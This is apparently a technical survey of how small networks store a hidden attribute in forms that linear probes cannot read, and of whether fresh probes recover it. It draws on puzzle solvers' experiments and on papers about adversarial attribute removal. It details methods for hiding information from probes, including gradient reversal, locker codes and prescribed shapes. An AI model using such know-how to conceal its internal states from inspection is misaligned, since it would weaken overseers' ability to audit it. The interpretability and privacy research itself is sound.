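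The food axis is roughly this plane viewed from the side. The central region becomes the middle of a line, and most of the texts around it fall on either side. Some of them can land in the middle, which would explain why one sum does a little worse than two.

One result seems to contradict the plane. The solver who found the food axis had first assigned each text to whichever class had the closer average activation, and was right only 49.5% of the time. The solver concluded that the country texts have no common centre. However, the test could not have found one. The difference between a point's squared distances to two averages m₁ and m₀ is

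‖x − m₁‖² − ‖x − m₀‖² = −2x·(m₁ − m₀) + constant

This rule is linear because the squared terms in x cancel, so it can barely separate the two groups when their averages nearly coincide. It would fail even if one group formed a perfect ring around the other. A better test for a centre is to measure every text's distance from the same point. The length of the whole activation is a crude version of this test, because it measures distance from zero, which is the wrong point, and mixes in the other features. In 79% of pairs, the length was greater for the text without a country.

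### How the linear signal disappears and returns

Before the ReLU at L, a linear probe can still predict country accurately. Nearly all of this linear signal is in 53 of the 64 neurons. A linear probe on the weighted sums of those 53 is right 98.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for one on the other 11. The 53 sums are negative for almost every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero and removes the linear signal they carry.

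The copy of the attribute based on distance remains after the ReLU. Classifying texts by their distance from the centre of the plane is 93.1% accurate before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate after it. The previous layer must have held both copies, because the step from that layer to the sums that enter the ReLU is linear. A linear step can rotate or stretch an arrangement of points but cannot create a new nonlinear one.

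The 53 silent neurons carry country, which is not very surprising because country is easy to read linearly from the previous layer, and most weighted sums of that layer would pick up some of it. A ReLU also passes no gradient back when its input is negative. If these neurons fell silent early in training, their incoming weights would have mostly stopped changing, and the linear copy may be left over from that time. The 11 working neurons are unusual because their weights cancel the linear trace of country while keeping the other seven features linearly readable.

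With so few working neurons, the activations at L vary in far fewer than 64 directions. This fits two other measurements. Quadratic probes stopped improving at about 12 directions, with an AUROC of about 0.99. A nonlinear probe penalized for each neuron it used needed only seven to predict country with 96.3% accuracy.

The next layer turns distance back into a signal that a weighted sum can read. In the example with four positions, two ReLU units are enough:

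max(0, u − 1) + max(0, −u − 1)

The sum is 0 for the country texts at −1 and 1 and 2 for the other texts at −3 and 3, so the network can output "country" whenever the sum is low.

A plane needs more units, because texts can lie in any direction from the centre. The 16 units that matter most for country all work in about the same way. Each outputs zero on one side of a line across the plane, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the line. The lines face outward in different directions. If 16 such units faced in evenly spaced directions and all their lines ran through the centre, the sum of their outputs would be nearly proportional to a point's distance from the centre, at between 5.03 and 5.13 times that distance in every direction. The directions in the real network are less even, so the boundary between "country" and "no country" is closer to an ellipse than a circle.

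### Does the network use this shape?

To find out, the solvers made causal edits, changing only one part of the activation at L and running the head on the result. The solver who found the plane held the 62 dimensions outside it fixed and tried positions all over the plane. The head predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it.

The next edits moved real texts straight towards the centre or straight away from it. When the solver moved inward texts without a country, the head's answer flipped to "country" 82.1% of the time. When it moved country texts outward, the answer flipped to "no country" 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. An edit that simply damaged the activation could also flip the country answer, but it would probably change the other answers too. Inward moves may have worked less often because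 the boundary is elliptical, so a point fairly close to the centre can still be outside the ellipse where it is narrow.

The plane came from a probe, so the head might rely on a somewhat different one. To check this, the solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the activation at L. For each text, this gives the direction in which a small change would alter the country answer fastest, and it requires neither a probe nor labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the head's use of country is close to two-dimensional. The gradients' plane and the probe's plane had an overlap of 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18, so the two are clearly related but tilted relative to each other. Less accurate probes found planes with an overlap of only about 0.33, so a single probe can be misleading about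 the details.

In another edit, the solver gave every text the same average position in the plane. Accuracy for country fell to 50.1%, while the other answers lost at most about two percentage points. The average position is near the centre, so the head probably answered "country" for nearly every text, which is right about half the time. The head evidently had no other source to correct these errors. The other 62 dimensions could still contain a trace of country that the head does not use, but finding one would take new probes trained on those dimensions alone.

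Unexpectedly, erasing the direction from the centre hardly affected the network's answers about food and sentiment, even though that direction reveals both. The head must also be able to get food and sentiment from elsewhere in the layer, whereas it depends on the plane for country.

Edits like these can create activations that no text would produce. For example, moving a point outward may make some of the 64 numbers negative, which a ReLU never outputs. The solver who described the exclusive-or used Distributed Alignment Search, which has less of this problem. It learns a direction in a layer such that exchanging the value along it between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The inserted value comes from a real activation, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be new. In this network, changing a single coordinate at L was enough to flip the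 answers.

### How did country come to be hidden?

BlueDot has described what the network predicts but doesn't explain on the puzzle's page how it trained the network. One solver expected that BlueDot had used adversarial training to make country hard for a linear probe to read at exactly this layer. Another assumed ordinary training and suggested that the network had put two features on one axis to save space.

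Lack of space is a poor explanation, because the layer has 64 neurons to store eight features and 53 of those neurons are almost always at zero. There is also some evidence that ordinary training gives a different result. In *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a*, another solver trained similar five-layer networks on the eight answers alone, with three of the layer's 64 numbers restricted to a chosen geometric shape. Linear probes still read country from the layer with an AUROC of at least 0.9996. That covers only two networks, and Saurez and colleagues found in modular-division experiments that a nonlinear head sometimes leads to nonlinear storage without any pressure to hide the answer. Still, it seems unlikely to be an accident that only one of the eight features has lost almost all of its linear trace.

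Even if BlueDot did train the network to hide country, it may not have used an adversary. It could have penalized the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which would target linear guardedness directly, or specified the shape in advance. Solvers have since used gradient reversal to hide country in their own networks, so adversarial training could plausibly have produced BlueDot's network, but the solvers have only inferred this.

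## Can the trainer choose the form in which the attribute is stored?

The trainer can largely choose the form, at least in small networks. The final task of the BlueDot puzzle tested this by asking for a network with an "even weirder representation" than the original. Four entries from 2026 are easy to compare because all use the original set-up, a small network trained on top of the frozen MiniLM. The first used gradient reversal and did not specify a shape. The second stored the answer in a neuron that depends on three other features. The third prescribed a ring for sentiment, and the fourth prescribed a sphere and a helix. Every entry except the third hid country.

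### Letting the network find a shape

The solver who had found the food axis in the original network gave country two dimensions of its own. The solver trained a linear adversary to predict country from those dimensions and used gradient reversal to train the encoder against it. Early in training, while the adversary was still off, a linear probe for country had an AUROC of about 0.78. By the end, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.519 and a nonlinear probe's was 0.974. The network predicted country with 94.9% accuracy, and its other seven outputs were at least as accurate.

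The texts that mention a country had split into two clumps, with the other texts in a band between them. In the original network the arrangement was reversed, with the country texts in the middle. The loss did not require clumps, but they are one of the simplest ways to give the two groups the same mean, which is enough to defeat a linear adversary. A ring or the original arrangement would work equally well, so another run might produce a different shape.

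The solver then added a loss to pull the country texts into two disks, and kept the adversary on. The texts formed a single cloud instead. The linear AUROC rose to 0.650, while the nonlinear AUROC stayed at 0.974 and country accuracy at 94.8%. The solver thought the loss had pulled the texts equally toward both disks, leaving them halfway between, and that probably no arrangement could satisfy the classification, secrecy and shape losses together.

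The second part of this explanation is doubtful, because the first network already had two clumps, good accuracy and a linear score near chance at the same time. The collapse could instead come from the way a shape loss is written. Suppose the disks have their centres at −1 and +1, and the loss adds up a text's squared distances to both. The loss is then 1 + 1 = 2 for a text at 0, and 0 + 4 = 4 for a text at either centre. It is therefore lowest when all the texts form a single cloud in the middle, and giving it more weight, as the solver suggested, would only make the cloud tighter. If the loss counted only the distance to the nearer centre, it would no longer push texts to the middle, but they could all gather at one centre.

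### Prescribing where each group lies

The solver who chose the sphere and the helix avoided this problem by specifying how each group as a whole should be spread out. In the sphere version, texts that mention a country lie on an inner shell and the others lie on an outer shell around the same centre. In the helix version, both groups surround a spring-shaped curve, with the country texts closer to it. Each group covers the whole shape, so the groups have the same mean and a weighted sum should not separate them.

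Three of the layer's 64 numbers held this code, and the other 61 were unrestricted. A fixed formula inside the network converted three raw values into a point on the sphere or helix. The solver added losses in stages and took several measurements at each stage. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the sphere first, then the helix.

| Training losses | Shape score | Linear probe | Effect of an edit | Mean task AUROC |
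|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers only | 0.202 / 0.118 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.9975 / 0.9963 |
| With transport for all texts together | 0.559 / 0.310 | 0.9993 / 0.9994 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.9974 / 0.9975 |
| With transport for each group instead | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.9998 / 0.9997 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.9962 / 0.9949 |
| With causal and anti-linear losses added | 0.9997 / 0.9940 | 0.574 / 0.671 | 3.08 / 1.90 | 0.9799 / 0.9739 |
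| With a second adversary added | 0.9997 / 0.9927 | 0.620 / 0.599 | 3.50 / 2.69 | 0.9674 / 0.9576 |

The shape score is the AUROC of a fixed rule that checks whether a text's distance from the centre or curve is closer to the target for country texts or the target for other texts. The linear probe uses all 64 numbers. To measure the effect of an edit, the solver replaced the three-number code with a target point for "country", then with one for "no country", and compared the network's country outputs. The table gives the average difference between these outputs before they are converted to probabilities. The last column gives the average AUROC of the network's answers.

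When training included no loss on the shape beyond the fixed formula, the shape scores were well below 0.5. The code therefore contained some information about country, but in reverse, with country texts tending to lie farther out. The texts also bunched together, scoring 0.80 on the sphere and 0.66 on the helix, where 1 means even coverage of the shape.

The solver spread them out with optimal transport, a method that measures how far one set of points must move to become another. For each batch, it draws as many target points as there are texts and minimises

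Σ P_ij · C_ij

where P_ij is the share of text i that goes to target j, and C_ij is a cost that grows with the distance between them. Each text must be fully assigned and each target fully used. (An extra term smooths the assignment and makes it faster to compute.) With targets at −1 and +1, two texts at 0 have a positive cost, while one text at each target costs nothing. Transport therefore penalizes the kind of collapse that ruined the two disks. It raised coverage to more than 0.99 for both shapes.

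But this version of the transport loss did not use the country labels, so it was just as low when the country texts were on the outer shell and the others on the inner one, and the shape scores remained poor. The solver then replaced it with a separate transport loss for each group and added two losses for individual texts, because matching whole groups gives only a weak signal about any one text. The first penalizes the gap between a text's distance and its group's target distance. The second classifies each text by which target distance it is closer to and penalizes wrong answers. If the targets were 1 for country texts and 2 for the rest, a country text at 1.3 would be classified correctly, but the first loss would still pull it towards 1. With these losses, the shape scores rose to almost 1.

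### Why the head can ignore a correct shape

The code now had the intended form, but it had almost no effect on the answer. An edit that should have turned "country" into "no country" changed the output by 0.02 for the sphere and 0.04 for the helix. Changes this small move the probability by at most about one percentage point, even for a text on which the network was undecided.

The head did not need the code because the other 61 numbers still contained a linear copy of country, with an AUROC of at least 0.9996. Reading a linear copy takes a single weighted sum, whereas computing a distance takes several ReLU units. Once the linear copy gives nearly correct answers, the loss has almost no gradient left, so training does little to develop the distance computation.

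*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that first predict named concepts and then compute an answer from them. Even when the concept predictions are accurate, the answer may depend on other information, because some designs also give the final predictor a bypass that carries unrestricted information about the input. The 61 free numbers served as such a bypass in the sphere and helix networks.

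A trainer can make the head use a code by editing the code during training and penalizing the network if its answer does not change accordingly. An earlier and more general version of this idea comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It computes

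v₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

v₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "yes" if v₁ + v₂ is greater than 1. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which is the intended behaviour. Suppose the trainer also wants v₁ to represent x₁ and v₂ to represent x₂. If we run the network on (1, 1) but replace v₁ with its value for the input (1, 0), the answer should still be "yes", because x₁ is 1 in both inputs. Instead, the sum becomes 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not greater than 1, and the answer changes to "no". Of the 32 possible swaps, six give the wrong answer, even though the network is right on every ordinary input.

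Their method, interchange intervention training, makes such swaps during training and penalizes wrong results. In this example, one update corrected all six. They also tested it on images of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For comparison, they trained a network with a loss that only made each digit linearly readable from its own part of a layer. On test images that put digits in positions where those digits never appeared in training, this network gave the intended answer after 20.5% of swaps, compared with 20.6% for ordinary training and 94.85% for interchange intervention training.

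Readability sometimes helped. On the training images, the comparison network passed 89% of the swaps, so its weakness was generalising to new combinations. In a navigation task with unfamiliar colour combinations, the readability loss raised the success rate after swaps from 44% to 68%, close to the 71% for interchange training. Making a code readable can therefore lead the head to use it, but does not do so reliably.

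The causal loss for the sphere and helix inserted target points into the three-number code and kept the other 61 numbers fixed. It penalized the network if the country answer did not match the inserted point or if the other seven answers changed. Another loss trained only the layers after the code. In some examples, it replaced the other 61 numbers with their batch average, which is the same for every text, so the head could learn to predict the country only from the shape.

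These losses, together with others that suppressed the linear copy, worked. In the final networks, the outputs after the two edits differed by 3.50 for the sphere. If the two outputs are equally far on either side of zero, this corresponds to probabilities of about 15% and 85%. Setting the code to zero lowered the AUROC of the country answer to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix.

The solver also swapped codes between texts with and without a country. This is a better test than inserting artificial target points, because each code comes from a real text. For the sphere, the swap changed the country output 92 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. For the helix, it was 128 times as much.

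### Copies elsewhere in the layer

To remove the linear copy, the solver applied gradient reversal to a linear adversary that read all 64 numbers. Another loss penalized the squared correlation between country and each number, in case the adversary missed something. A linear probe's AUROC fell from almost 1 to 0.574 for the sphere and 0.671 for the helix.

The solver then added a second adversary that read only the 61 numbers outside the code, along with a correlation penalty on those numbers. For the helix, this reduced linear leakage in those numbers and the whole layer. For the sphere, the score on the 61 numbers barely changed, from 0.576 to 0.573, and the score on the whole layer rose from 0.574 to 0.620. The trainer needs to check the whole layer as well as the 61 numbers, since a linear probe can combine weak traces in the code with traces outside it. Both adversaries were linear,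 so they did not directly penalize nonlinear copies of the attribute.

The ring entry had more trouble with leftover copies. Its solver wanted texts with positive sentiment to lie on a circle and the rest at its centre, so that distance from the centre would indicate sentiment. The first version put the ring in two of the 64 dimensions of layer L and used a strong penalty to bring the two groups' means together in the other dimensions. The ring formed, and distance from its centre predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer was still 93% accurate.

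A probe can use a small difference between the group means if the activations vary even less within each group. Suppose one of the 64 numbers has a bell-shaped distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the means differ by 0.03. The squared difference is only 0.0009, so a penalty on it is almost zero, but a threshold halfway between the means classifies 93% of the texts correctly. The solver's probe rescaled each number to the same spread, which makes such differences easy to find. A penalty on the difference relative to the spread within each group would be more useful.

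The solver also tried a stronger adversary, which damaged the whole layer. The final version moved the ring to two dimensions of the update between layers, v = h₃ − h₂, where h₂ is the activation at L and h₃ is the activation one layer later. The solver set the corresponding weights in the last layer to zero to keep the other features' outputs from using these dimensions. The ring formed with a radius of about 0.87, the texts at the centre were on average about 0.02 away from it, and the network's final answer about sentiment was more than 90% accurate.

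This solved a narrower problem, because it hid sentiment only in the two reserved dimensions. Sentiment remained linearly readable in every layer and in the full 64-number update. A linear probe on the reserved dimensions was right 32% of the time, which the solver described as chance, but reversing its answers would make it right 68% of the time. Equal means don't prevent this, because a linear rule can still do better than chance when the means are equal.

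The sphere network's adversary reduced the linear AUROC to 0.574 in a layer that also served seven other features. This is evidence that the ring solver's conclusion, that a feature in a shared layer inevitably leaves linear copies across many dimensions, does not hold in general. Giving the feature its own dimensions makes it easier to hide from a linear probe, but the losses and their weights also seem to matter.

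### An answer whose location depends on other features

The solver who had found the plane in the original network designed a code without a fixed location. Eight of the 64 neurons at layer L act as "lockers". A text's locker depends on whether it is a question, whether it mentions a number and whether it mentions a colour. Each of the eight possible combinations is the address of one locker. The selected locker holds the answer about country, a partner locker holds the opposite answer, and the other six stay neutral. Two texts about Peru can therefore store "country" in different neurons.

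Eight lockers make only four pairs, so two addresses have to share each pair. If lockers 1 and 2 are partners and the values are +1 and −1, the pair looks like this:

| The address selects | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Locker 1 | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) |
| Locker 2 | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) |

If the two addresses are equally common, the average in both columns is (0, 0), so the pair satisfies linear guardedness. Anyone who knows the address can still read the answer from a single neuron. Linear guardedness depends here on the addresses sharing a pair. If each address had its own pair, subtracting the second locker from the first in every pair and adding the results would reveal country linearly.

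The trained network was 98.9% accurate on country and at least 94.5% on every answer. A linear probe on the whole layer was 63.6% accurate. The selected locker contained the correct answer for 99.0% of the test texts. The solver tried several sizes of code, and eight lockers was the largest that trained well and that the head used.

Training combined three aims: accurate answers, the intended values in the lockers, and no readable copy of the attribute in the other 56 neurons. The solver found that the design failed if any one of these was left out. Earlier versions learned the locker code but kept nonlinear copies of the attribute elsewhere, so the solver trained adversarial probes alongside the network to remove them. Afterwards, even a nonlinear probe on those 56 neurons was only 66.6% accurate.

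However, a quadratic probe on the layer was still about 99% accurate, because the answer can be written as a sum of products of two values, which such a probe can learn. For each pair of lockers, let D be the first locker's value minus the second's. In the pair that a text uses, let s be +1 if the address selects the first locker and −1 if it selects the second. D is then +2s for a country text and −2s for any other, so s × D gives the answer. The two addresses that share a pair differ in at least one of the three features, so the probe can use that feature in place of s. Unused pairs have D = 0, so adding these products over all four pairs gives the right answer for every text. Although the address involves three features, decoding it is hardly more complex than computing the single product with food in the original network.

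The solver's edits confirmed that the head used the lockers. Reversing the values in the selected pair flipped the country answer 94.5% of the time, and setting all lockers to neutral reduced accuracy to 50.3%. But rewriting a random pair that the address had not selected also flipped the answer 28.7% of the time, when ideally it would have no effect. A head that added up the products for all pairs would be sensitive to such edits, because it would rely on the unused pairs being neutral. The head may have learned something like this, since nothing in ordinary texts trains it to do otherwise.

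With neutral lockers, six of the other seven answers barely changed. The exception was "mentions a part of the body", which the network had partly stored in the locker neurons meant for country.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, found a way to prevent this in small networks that compress and reconstruct colours. To make a concept easy to remove, they fixed it in a known place, using a loss that pulled examples labelled "red" towards one dimension. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough. When they deleted that dimension's weights, the network could no longer reproduce red, but it also lost cyan, the opposite colour, which was represented along the same dimension.

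They solved this by adding losses that pushed all examples out of the dimension. They gave these losses more weight early in training, then shifted the emphasis to pulling red in. In the best resulting network, deleting the dimension raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.34 and did not affect cyan. A trainer who wants to keep a hidden code separate from other features could use the same approach and add an adversary to remove copies of the hidden attribute from the rest of the layer.

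### Competition between shape, secrecy and accuracy

The sphere and helix networks became less accurate overall as they hid country better. Between the first and last stages, the mean task AUROC fell from 0.9975 to 0.9674 for the sphere and from 0.9963 to 0.9576 for the helix. The AUROC for the country answer hardly fell, ending at 0.9996 for the sphere and 0.9949 for the helix. Nearly all of the decline was in the other seven features, whose average fell from about 0.997 to 0.963 for the sphere and from 0.996 to 0.952 for the helix.

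Most of the decline came in the last two stages, but it isn't clear how much of it was caused by hiding the attribute. The solver introduced the first adversary together with the causal losses, the correlation penalty and the extra training of the head, any of which could have interfered with the other features. The last stage added only the second adversary and its correlation penalty, and mean accuracy fell by another 0.0125 for the sphere and 0.0163 for the helix. For the sphere, the attribute also became easier to read linearly from the whole layer, so it was no better hidden despite the loss of accuracy.

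The head also limits how complex the code can be. The solver first tried a helix with three turns, but the later layers could not decode it reliably, so the final version had one. Even with one turn, the texts covered the helix less evenly than the sphere (0.78 against almost 1). Inserting target points changed the country output less for the helix than for the sphere (2.69 against 3.50), but swapping codes between texts changed it more (7.19 against 4.44).

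The solvers mostly report a single final network for each design, so it is hard to know how repeatable these results are. The difference between linear scores of 0.620 for the sphere and 0.599 for the helix could easily be due to the random starting weights. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment, and all formed the intended geometry, although deleting red's dimension was much more selective in some than in others. Their colour networks had only four or five dimensions at the relevant layer and were not trained to hide anything from a probe.

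## Do newly trained probes still find the attribute?

Newly trained probes still find the attribute in most experiments, although usually less accurately than they would have without the adversarial training. Researchers test this by freezing the trained encoder, computing its activations and training a new probe on them. The best-known example is *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), which used tweets and treated the tweet author's race, gender or age as the protected attribute.

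The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, whose creators had estimated each author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose author's race was estimated with more than 80% confidence. Because the labels depend partly on wording, race is unusually easy to predict from the text. The gender and age labels came from a smaller corpus of 436 users, whom annotators had labelled by hand. Age had two values, 18 to 34 and 35 or over.

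One main task was to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the name removed. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time for both the main task and the attribute.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates its activation after each word. The training aimed to hide the attribute in the encoder's final activation, a list of 300 numbers. The head and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and the adversary acted on the encoder through gradient reversal with λ = 1. The fresh probe had the same design, training tweets and test tweets as the adversary.

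When the main task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 epochs it was 49.0%, but a fresh probe on the same encoder reached 56.0%. The table gives the accuracies for this and the other combinations, in percent. The last column is the difference in percentage points between the fresh probe and the adversary.

| Main task and attribute | Main task without adversary | Main task with adversary | Fresh probe without adversary | Fresh probe with adversary | Difference |
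|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 6.9 |

The first difference is 5.0 instead of 7.0, apparently because Elazar and Goldberg count 49% accuracy as 51%, which is what reversing the answers would give. Adversarial training removed 59% of the leakage in the first row but only 16% for gender. A network trained directly to predict gender was 67.7% accurate, so the probe, at 58.5%, still recovered almost half of what that network could learn from the text.

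They also trained on data in which race and sentiment were correlated, which is closer to many real uses. The probe's own data remained balanced, so it could not score well from sentiment alone. Its accuracy at predicting race was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one.

### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap by strengthening the adversary, with mixed results. Widening its hidden layer from 300 to 8,000 units lowered the fresh probe's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, the probe's accuracy was lowest with 500 units, at 54.3%, but reached 60.2% with 5,000 units, slightly higher than with no adversary. For race, with sentiment as the main task, no wider adversary helped.

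Raising λ had similarly uneven effects. For gender, the best value was 1.5, which gave a probe accuracy of 54.9%. For race, raising λ to 3 increased the probe's accuracy to 60.2%, and at 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing.

Five adversaries with different starting weights worked more reliably, lowering the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. The model scored between three and five points lower on the main task than it did with no adversary. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task. Making adversaries deeper, giving them a head start or periodically resetting their weights did not improve on these results.

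No setting brought the fresh probe's accuracy down to 50%. The smaller differences between settings mean little, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 tweets has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and variation between training runs adds to that.

### Why a fresh probe can succeed where the adversary failed

The fresh probe had an easier problem than the adversary, though no advantage in design or data. The adversary lags behind an encoder that keeps changing, while the fresh probe trains on fixed activations for as many passes as it needs. If the probe is logistic, its loss is also convex, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

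An adversary at chance may be only one gradient step from a perfect probe. Suppose an activation has two components, and the adversary has weights w = (2, 0), so it uses only the first. The encoder has removed the attribute from the first component, but the second is still 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The adversary gives every text a probability of 0.5. If we freeze the encoder and update the adversary with one gradient step of size 0.1, its weights become (2, 0.05). The probabilities are then 0.512 for one group and 0.488 for the other. These are close to 0.5 but on the correct side of it for every text, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

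In adversarial training, the encoder would start to remove this second trace as soon as the adversary detected it. But an activation with 300 components can hold many such traces, and there may always be some that the adversary has not yet detected.

Elazar and Goldberg considered another explanation, that the encoder had learned to hide the attribute only in the tweets it was trained on. They trained new probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes' accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully hidden the attribute even in its training tweets.

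They also looked for the source of the leakage by combining parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained with five. When the LSTM came from the first and the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) came from the second, a probe for race was 67.8% accurate. With the parts swapped, it was 59.3% accurate, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined the words, though the embeddings contributed too. Tweets on which the probes agreed contained rarer words than tweets on which they were evenly split, perhaps because rare words receive too few training updates to lose their association with one group.

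These checks are consistent with the adversary lagging behind, but they do not rule out other explanations. A direct test would be to freeze the encoder and keep training the same adversary to see whether it catches up with the fresh probe.

### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the newly trained probes had found. A probe can use a pattern that holds in most text, such as women writing "as a mother", or a coincidence. If a few of the women in a small corpus happen to tweet about football, a probe may learn that football indicates a female author. It would then do well on other tweets from that corpus and fail elsewhere.

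They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on authors who were not in the training data, first from the same corpus and then from others. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| 100 other Twitter users | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
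| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

Outside the original corpus, nearly all the probes scored close to chance, even on networks trained without an adversary. Those networks may therefore never have learned a general sign of gender or age that an adversary could remove. The main exception was the age probe on blogs, which did better on the adversarially trained network. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 people some of the tweets for which the probes had identified the writer's gender most confidently, and they could not tell the men's tweets from the women's.

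The reply weakens the claim that these networks encode gender and age in general, and so the worry that their decisions about new text would depend on those attributes. Anyone making such a claim has to test the probe on new samples. But the reply does not explain why the fresh probe did better than the adversary. Both used the same tweets, so any coincidence that helped the probe was also available to the adversary, and the encoder had been trained to remove it. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as separate from the original finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

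They also did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had applied their race probe to 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and it was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets. The 166,000 tweets came from the same corpus, so this does not show that the probe would work on a different one, but it makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance in a small sample.

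How much the reply matters also depends on why the attribute is hidden. If the goal is privacy, a pattern that holds in only one corpus can still do harm, because an attacker may have labelled examples from that corpus.

The same problem affects some newer tests. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) trained logistic probes on the activations of four pretrained audio models, none of which had been trained to hide anything. On one model, the probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly. But the recordings came from only five people, who could appear in both the training and test data, so the probe could have recognised their individual voices.

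### Speakers the adversary has never heard

Adversarial training can also have the opposite problem, hiding the identities of people in the training data but not of anyone else. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, studied speech recognition in which an encoder on the user's device sends activations to a server, which turns them into text. They wanted the activations to preserve the words but hide the speaker, so they used gradient reversal to train the encoder against an adversary that tried to identify which of 251 people was speaking.

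They measured privacy by how often the adversary identified a known speaker after five more epochs of training on the frozen encoder. They also measured it by speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained a separate, standard speaker recognition system on the encoder's activations and tested it on 29 people who were not in its training data. They report its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means less privacy.

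| Input to the attacker | Known speakers identified (%) | Verification error, new speakers (%) | Words transcribed wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio features | 93.1 | 5.7 | – |
| Encoder without adversary | 46.3 | 23.1 | 10.9 |
| Encoder with adversary, weight 0.5 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Encoder with adversary, weight 2 | 2.5 | 19.6 | 12.5 |

Adversarial training hid the identities of known speakers almost completely, reducing identification accuracy to near the 0.4% or so expected from guessing. But it made new speakers slightly easier to verify. Ordinary training for speech recognition had already provided most of their protection, raising the verification error from 5.7% to 23.1%.

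Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have needed more speakers, more capacity or a different weight, or that learning to identify people does not prepare it for verification. The verification system also differed from the adversary in design and training data. It trained on about 1,400 hours of audio, including artificially altered copies, while the adversary had 97 hours. The verification system might therefore have recognised the known speakers too, but the researchers did not test it on them.

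The result also limits how much of the adversary's failure we can attribute to the encoder changing during training. Here the adversary got extra training on a frozen encoder and still identified only 2.5% of the known speakers. An attacker with a different design and more data may find information that an adversary misses even with this extra training.

The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) still lists incomplete removal as a weakness of adversarial training, along with instability and sensitivity to the adversary's capacity. It cites Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets for the incomplete removal, so it adds no new evidence from speech.

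### A wider range of data, and a stronger attack

Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested adversarial training on seven datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained the adversary on the last layer before the output, then trained a fresh probe of the same design on a dataset half the size of the network's training set.

They also developed a stronger attack called de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate network to predict the attribute from ordinary inputs, so that its activations encode the attribute clearly. The attacker then trains a small network to convert each censored activation into the first network's activation for the same input. Finally, the attacker uses a probe to predict the attribute from the converted activations.

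The table gives accuracy in percent. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common class.

| Main task; hidden attribute | Main task without and with adversary | Guessing | Probe without adversary | Probe with adversary | With de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death; patient's age | 84.3, 80.2 | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Gender in photos; race | 90.4, 90.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
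| Gender in photos; identity | 98.8, 97.9 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Indoors or outdoors; type of scene | 91.4, 90.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Age of tweet's author; identity | 76.2, 58.0 | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Review score; author's identity | 57.8, 56.8 | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Identity in photos; same photo or not | 77.3, 52.0 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | – |

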